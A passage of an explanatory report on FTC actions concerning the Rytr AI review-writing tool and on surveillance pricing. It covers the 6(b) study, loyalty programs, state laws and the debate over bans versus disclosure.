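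These were ordinary deception cases. Nguyen had warned in Rio that sellers might use the term "artificial intelligence" to exaggerate what a product does or to justify a higher price, and both Republican and Democratic commissioners were willing to act against that. The fifth case, against a company called Rytr, was the only one in the sweep to split them along party lines, 3–2, as Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* notes.

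### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, from job descriptions to song lyrics. One of them, "Testimonial & Review," wrote product reviews. The user entered a product title, keywords or a description, and chose a tone. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month.

The Commission alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had entered. A user who entered little more than a product's name might get a review describing experiences that nobody had had. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The complaint included no example of a published review.

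The Commission charged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also charged that the service was unfair because it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, agreeing not to offer any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

Consumer Reports (2024) urged the Commission to approve the settlement, arguing that customers would most likely use the service to produce fraudulent reviews. The commissioners finalized the order on December 16, 2024, again by a 3–2 vote.

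### When is a toolmaker responsible?

The first charge rests on a doctrine that dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing manufacturer had put false wool labels on its goods. The shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't. The Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had supplied the means of deceiving those customers.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the doctrine did not apply to Rytr, which had made no false statement of its own. He reasoned that a false label is deceptive whoever uses it, whereas an honest customer could use Rytr's tool to write a first draft and then correct the mistakes. He wrote that if a product were illegal merely because someone could use it to deceive, pencils, printers and smartphones would be illegal too.

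He accepted that the maker of a general-purpose tool is sometimes liable, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to break the law. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's Betamax decision, in which the Court held that selling video recorders did not infringe copyright because people could also use them lawfully. He added that banning a writing tool raised free speech concerns, and that it was too early to regulate AI aggressively.

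The lack of a single published review seriously weakens the Commission's case, especially for banning a whole function. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't make up details about a product and a pencil maker cannot see what its customers write. Rytr's records showed that some accounts produced thousands of reviews, far more than one honest shopper could need. If the Commission had shown that Rytr noticed such accounts, or that their reviews appeared online, it might have met Ferguson's test.

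Nguyen and Khan had wanted to look "upstream" from the person who commits a fraud to the company that makes it possible. At the summit, Khan's examples included internet phone companies that carried illegal robocalls, and Walmart, which she said had knowingly facilitated payments to scammers. The Rytr complaint did not allege such knowledge.

### The Commission reverses itself

Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the Commission canceled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Commission had only two members by then, Ferguson and Mark Meador, and Rytr had consented.

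The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted the reasoning of Ferguson's dissent. The commissioners found that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, because it did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published the reviews. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation could not benefit consumers, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue.

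The decision allows a stronger case of the same kind, because the commissioners accepted that a supplier can be liable if it has reason to know what a customer is doing. They also named DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement they meant to continue.

### What the agency kept

Jake Denton succeeded Nguyen as the FTC's technology chief. By May 2026, the FTC listed Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer.

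The agency also removed three AI posts published under Khan from its website, including the Office of Technology's July 2024 post on open-weight models. Staff posts are not binding, so the removal did not change the law, but companies lost some guidance on how the agency's technologists saw it. The removal was probably not a rejection of open-weight models, because the AI Action Plan encouraged them.

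On deception, Ferguson's position is close to Nguyen's. Two days after his Rytr dissent, Ferguson (2024) said that the FTC should act if a company used a deepfake to invent an endorsement, or an AI-generated video to misrepresent what its product does. By autumn 2026 he was saying that companies are responsible for their AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Nguyen had likewise argued that existing laws apply to new tools. Because deception doesn't require intent, a company that uses an AI agent for sales cannot excuse the agent's false promise by saying that no employee wrote it.

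Nguyen and Ferguson differ over when companies that supply a technology should be responsible for harm done with it. Nguyen wanted enforcers to look for the company whose technology or business model makes the harm possible. Under the test in Ferguson's dissent, the developer of a general-purpose agent is liable for a swindler's use of it only if the developer knew or had reason to know about the fraud. A developer may keep detailed logs of what its agent does for each customer, and the FTC would need people who can read them to prove what the developer had reason to know.

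## Surveillance pricing, from FTC study to state laws, 2024–2026

Much of Nguyen's work since 2025 concerns surveillance pricing, the use of data about a person to set the price or discount they are offered. This work extends her argument about business models, since a company that has collected data to choose which ads a customer sees can use the same data to estimate how much the customer will pay.

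### What counts as surveillance pricing

With surveillance pricing, two people can see different prices for the same thing at the same time because the seller knows different things about them. This differs from what the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, calls dynamic pricing, in which retailers adjust prices in response to supply, demand, the season or a competitor's price, sometimes almost instantly. A ride home may cost more in the rain, but everyone who requests the same ride at that moment faces the same increase.

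Definitions of surveillance pricing vary, which matters when legislatures have to write one into law. In Senate testimony, Hedges (2026) used the term for pricing with behavioral data that companies collect without consumers' awareness or informed consent, a definition that would exclude companies that obtained proper consent. The FTC now prefers "personalized pricing," which it defines as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Novak (2026) reports in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* that several news organizations, and even Consumer Reports, adopted the milder term within days.

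### The FTC's study

In July 2024 the commissioners voted 5–0 to open a 6(b) study of surveillance pricing (Alston & Bird, 2026). The orders went to eight companies: Accenture, Bloomreach, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, McKinsey, PROS, Revionics and Task Software. The FTC chose them as intermediaries whose software, data or advice other businesses can use to set prices. Studying one such supplier can show what many shops are able to do. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the inquiry and wrote that the data involved could reveal "some of our most intimate details."

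FTC staff published research summaries on January 17, 2025, the same day as their report on AI partnerships. The summaries drew on documents from six of the companies, which together had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers. Staff described tools that could use a shopper's location, demographics, purchase history, mouse movements and abandoned online carts. Some of the tools adjusted prices or discounts, while others sorted customers into groups or changed the order in which products appeared.

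The figure of 250 counts the intermediaries' clients, not the businesses that charged people different prices. The study's examples are all hypothetical, because staff had to protect the companies' confidential information. In the best known, a shop's software profiles a customer as a new parent who is not very sensitive to price, perhaps because the customer chose fast delivery, and shows that customer more expensive baby thermometers first. This is steering, and each thermometer may still cost the same for everyone. Hepner (2026), a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, cited this hypothetical example in Senate testimony.

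Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from the release, objecting to publishing early summaries before the study was complete. Their objection was reasonable, since hypothetical examples can't show how common a practice is, but the FTC did not go on to answer that question. The agency had asked for public comments alongside the summaries, and Ferguson withdrew the request later that month, after becoming chair, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In on Dynamic and Algorithmic Pricing*. Novak reported that the Trump administration stopped the study itself in 2025. In the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026), Ferguson and Meador wrote that the extent of the practice, which the study could have helped them determine, "is not well understood."

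### From targeted ads to targeted prices

Nguyen covered the history in two essays for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, adapted from her July 2025 speech to privacy engineers. The first, *The Price of Surveillance*, divides the past century into four phases.

From the 1920s to the 1980s, companies targeted crudely defined groups. They could rent mailing lists of dentists, ministers or left-handed golfers. In the second phase, from the 1980s to the 2000s, web cookies and customer databases let them track individuals. Around 2000, shoppers discovered that Amazon was selling the same DVD at different prices to different people. Amazon said it was varying prices at random to see how sales responded, and denied using demographics.

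In the third phase, social media and smartphones added data on people's location and behavior. Nguyen cites a 2014 study in which researchers at Northeastern University used the accounts and cookies of over 300 people to test 16 shopping and travel sites. They found cases of price discrimination and steering, such as pushing some users toward more expensive hotels. In the fourth phase, since 2020, companies have also been able to use machine learning to infer a person's mood, health risks or willingness to pay. Nguyen's main point is that companies can use pixels, cookies and the tracking code inside apps for pricing as easily as for advertising.

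The history she recounts is better evidence of what companies can do than of what they actually do. Amazon said the DVD prices were an experiment and did not depend on who the buyer was. The Northeastern study comes closest to showing personalized pricing in use, but it is more than a decade old.

### How to investigate a price

Nguyen's second essay, *The Next Frontier of Surveillance*, proposes that investigators start from a harm and work back to its cause, examine the infrastructure that gathers the data, or study particular pricing methods. Her infrastructure cases include Avast, an antivirus company that the FTC accused of collecting its users' browsing data and selling it to over 100 companies through a subsidiary. The FTC's order banned Avast from selling browsing data for advertising. Such an order could also limit the data that reaches pricing software, even though the case wasn't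 about prices.

Her pricing cases involve practices related to surveillance pricing. The Justice Department and several states accused RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents through shared data. Shoppers sued JCPenney over false discounts, including one on an air fryer advertised as marked down from $60 to $39.99 when it had been priced at $39.99 for months. Neither case required proof that a company had set different prices for individual people.

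Proving that a price depends on the buyer is harder, and Nguyen's examples suggest why. Websites such as CamelCamelCamel record how an Amazon price changes over time, but not why. To find out whether the buyer makes a difference, investigators need many people, or test accounts with different histories, to check the same item at the same time. Dana Calacci of Penn State used a similar approach to study pay on ride-hailing apps, building a tool that 45 drivers used to contribute records of 76,000 rides. The platforms kept 20–30% of each fare. Outside tests can reveal a pattern, but an agency usually needs the company's records to learn which data produced it. Nguyen's team at the FTC had drafted requests for those inputs and variables.

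### *The Loyalty Trap*

Many customers agree to be tracked when they join loyalty programs, so retailers don't always need to track them secretly. Nguyen and Samuel Levine, who had led the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Khan, examined these programs in *The Loyalty Trap* (2025), defining them broadly enough to include paid memberships such as Amazon Prime. The paper describes three stages: the hook, the hack and the hike.

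Loyalty programs attract customers by offering a reward for joining. To play McDonald's Monopoly game in 2025, customers had to join its loyalty program, whose nearly 10,000-word privacy policy lets the company track their location and browsing and predict their "psychological trends." McDonald's told investors that its average customer visited 10.5 times in the year before joining and 26 times in the year after. The program may have caused much of that increase, but people who have already started visiting more often are also more likely to join.

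In the hack, the company learns from what members do. Consumer Reports found that one of the grocery chain Kroger's customer profiles was 62 pages long and included guesses about income, education and household size, and that Kroger reportedly shared loyalty data with more than 50 companies. Levine and Nguyen also quote the consultants FasterCapital, which suggested separating "bargain hunters" from "premium shoppers" and pricing accordingly, and Kearney, which advised "hacking human psychology." The quotes don't show how many retailers took the advice.

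Companies raise prices once members find it hard to leave. Amazon Prime cost $79 a year in 2014 and $139 in 2025. Starbucks and Dunkin' made their points worth less. The FTC alleged that canceling an Uber subscription could take 32 actions across 23 screens. It also alleged that Fleetcor marketed its fuel cards as saving money but charged hidden fees that left some customers worse off than if they had bought fuel directly.

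Strong evidence shows that companies collect a great deal of data through loyalty programs and that many programs have become less generous. The evidence linking the two is weaker, because higher membership fees and points that are worth less generally affect every member, regardless of what the company knows about them. Levine and Nguyen call the programs laboratories for the future of pricing, which is partly a prediction.

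Their advice to state enforcers follows the same stages, and most of it needs no new law:

- **Hooks.** Most states have their own versions of Section 5 and can sue over false promises. The FTC alleged that Uber advertised savings of $25 a month without subtracting a fee that was typically $9.99.
- **Hacks.** State privacy laws generally limit data collection to what is reasonably necessary. They let "bona fide" loyalty programs withhold some benefits from people who refuse data sales, but Levine and Nguyen point out that the limits on collection still apply. A state could therefore make a grocer show why it needs a shopper's location to award points.
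- **Hikes.** States can use laws on automatic renewal and "click to cancel" against companies that make paid programs hard to leave.

They also urge states to question whether a program with trivial rewards is "bona fide" and whether members have really consented. Colorado, for example, does not recognize consent that a company obtains through manipulative design.

### An invented example: how a coupon can raise a price

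Suppose a store sells detergent to everyone for $10. It then raises the list price to $13 and sends personal coupons through its app. Ana often compares prices and leaves without buying, so she gets $4 off and pays $9. Ben buys the same brand every month, so he gets $1 off and pays $12.

Both see a discount. Ana pays $1 less than before and Ben pays $2 more, so the store takes in $21 from the pair instead of $20. Neither can tell from the app what the other paid, or that the old price was $10.

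A law that exempts discounts would allow all of this. It is unclear whether a law that bans only higher personalized prices would cover Ben's $12, which is higher than the old price but lower than the list price. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, quoted in EPIC's *New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing* (2026), warned that exempting discounts set by algorithm could raise prices overall and give every shopper a reason to join the loyalty program and hand over data.

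### What the states have passed

In spring 2026, Maryland became the first state to restrict surveillance pricing itself. Its law covers grocery stores and, according to CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores*, restricts both rapid price changes and prices that use surveillance data. The law exempts loyalty programs, subscriptions, promotional offers and temporary discounts, and shoppers can't sue under it.

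**Connecticut** had passed a surveillance pricing law by June 2026 (ManageEngine, 2026). The law appears to prohibit the practice rather than only require disclosure, because Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reported that two states already prohibited it for certain products and services.

**New Jersey** followed on July 23, 2026. Its Fair Price Protection Act bans surveillance pricing for groceries, whether the data comes from online tracking or from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a store change prices within seconds, but they normally show every shopper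 the same price.

A 2025 **New York** law requires a business that sets a price with an algorithm and personal data to post the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law also bars the use of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, disability or sex, to set prices, according to EPIC's *Surveillance Pricing*. Retailers challenged the disclosure rule in court, and an appeal was pending in April 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *Surveillance Pricing* (2026). In June the legislature sent the governor a bill to ban surveillance pricing for some goods and services.

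Colorado's legislature went further and passed an economy-wide ban covering wages as well as prices, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. More than 60 bills were pending in over half the states in April 2026, according to Kelley Drye.

### Nguyen's case against exemptions

Hepner and Nguyen (2026), in *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing*, argue that Maryland's exemptions permit most of what the law is supposed to ban. They make the same objection to Polis's veto. Polis had said that a ban might stop companies from offering lower prices, and they responded with the example of a toothbrush that a company sells for anything from $2 to $10. A customer who pays $9.99 gets a "lower" price than the maximum but pays almost five times as much as a customer who pays $2.

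Hepner and Nguyen would protect a discount only if the company advertises it publicly, defines its terms clearly and applies them to every eligible customer. A discount for students, seniors or veterans qualifies if customers volunteer the information and the discount requires it. Cheaper matinee tickets and end-of-season sales need no protection, because they don't use personal data. They would treat loyalty programs the same way as discounts, with public terms for all members.

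Nguyen also made the argument in a 2026 *New York Times* essay, "Surveillance Prices. Hidden Fees. Shifting Costs. This Madness Must Stop." In August she backed *Five Corporate Loopholes Are Undermining Surveillance Pricing Bans* (2026), a brief on the five most common loopholes from Hepner's organization, the American Economic Liberties Project. Three are exemptions for loyalty programs, personalized discounts and subscriptions. The other two concern definitions. A ban on individual prices may miss prices for very small groups, and a ban on "higher" prices may lack a clear baseline, as in Ben's case.

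The public-terms test is clear and fairly easy to enforce, but some familiar promotions would fail it. Many shops email a coupon to customers who haven't bought anything for six months. The coupon would fail because the shop uses each person's purchase history and doesn't advertise the offer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A Price to Pay* describes this as a general difficulty for lawmakers, who want to stop some practices without losing discounts that people like. Hepner and Nguyen could answer that the shop need only publish the offer and give it to everyone who qualifies. That would preserve the coupon, though regular customers might wait six months to get it.

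### Do personalized prices hurt buyers?

Opponents of bans argue that personalized prices can help people with less money. If Ana could not afford detergent at $10, her coupon lets her buy it. A store that must charge everyone the same price may set it too high for her. The R Street Institute's *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* (2026) argues that algorithmic pricing benefits businesses and consumers, and that differing state rules will hold back innovation.

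This is a serious argument, but companies estimate willingness to pay, which isn't the same as income. A poor parent who needs a thermometer tonight may accept a high price, while a rich shopper with time to compare may not. In her second Yale essay, Nguyen makes the related point that people with urgent needs or little time are the least able to search for a better deal.

The research supports parts of both cases. In a 2023 study that the FTC cites, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at an online recruiting company to estimate the effect of personalized prices. More than 60% of customers would have gained, but the rest would have lost more in total than those customers gained. The customers were businesses buying a recruiting service, so the proportions may be different for groceries.

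The effects of personalized pricing also depend on competition. A monopolist with perfect information could charge every buyer the most that buyer would pay, but real companies have imperfect data and rivals who can undercut them. The FTC's commissioners also cite a 2024 study by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, which found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can. This finding gives some support to Nguyen's concern about large platforms that have more data than their competitors. The commissioners concluded from the limited research that personalized pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers at others' expense, and becomes less likely to benefit consumers as it grows more sophisticated.

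There is less evidence about actual prices. Novak notes that Instacart drew criticism in 2025 for charging some customers nearly 25% more than others for the same item, but a price difference alone doesn't show that personal data caused it. Hepner and Nguyen describe a lawsuit in which subscribers allege that the *Washington Post* used data on their income, location and browsing to set subscription prices.

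Hepner and Nguyen also cite a poll in which 72% of voters said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone got the same price. The result suggests that many people care about equal treatment even when it costs them money, but it doesn't show that a ban would make goods cheaper.

Although the evidence is thin, Nguyen argues that waiting for more would be harmful. She wrote that regulators dealt with commercial surveillance only after companies had built the infrastructure for it, and should not repeat the mistake with prices. Her argument supports investigating now more than it supports any particular ban, but because the FTC abandoned its study, it is harder for states to rely on someone else to investigate first.

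### Disclosure or a ban?

On August 19, 2026, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 for the FTC to seek comments on the proposed policy statement. They wrote that the agency has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. But where shoppers reasonably expect one price for everyone, a company should clearly disclose that it personalizes the price, the basis for the price and the types of data involved. Failing to do so would probably violate Section 5. Comments closed on September 25.

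The proposal is stricter than the New York notice, which tells shoppers only that an algorithm used their data. It would also cover a company that presents a price as a reward for past purchases when it is a higher price based on the customer's disposable income. But it still relies on notice and choice, the approach Nguyen considers broken. The commissioners reasoned that informed shoppers could switch to a private browser or another store. Consumer Reports objected that people should not have to read detailed disclosures for every item, and that the disclosures would be useful only if shoppers could tell whether their price was above or below the average. Under the proposal, Ben might learn that the store had used his purchase history to set his price, but he still wouldn't know that Ana paid $9.
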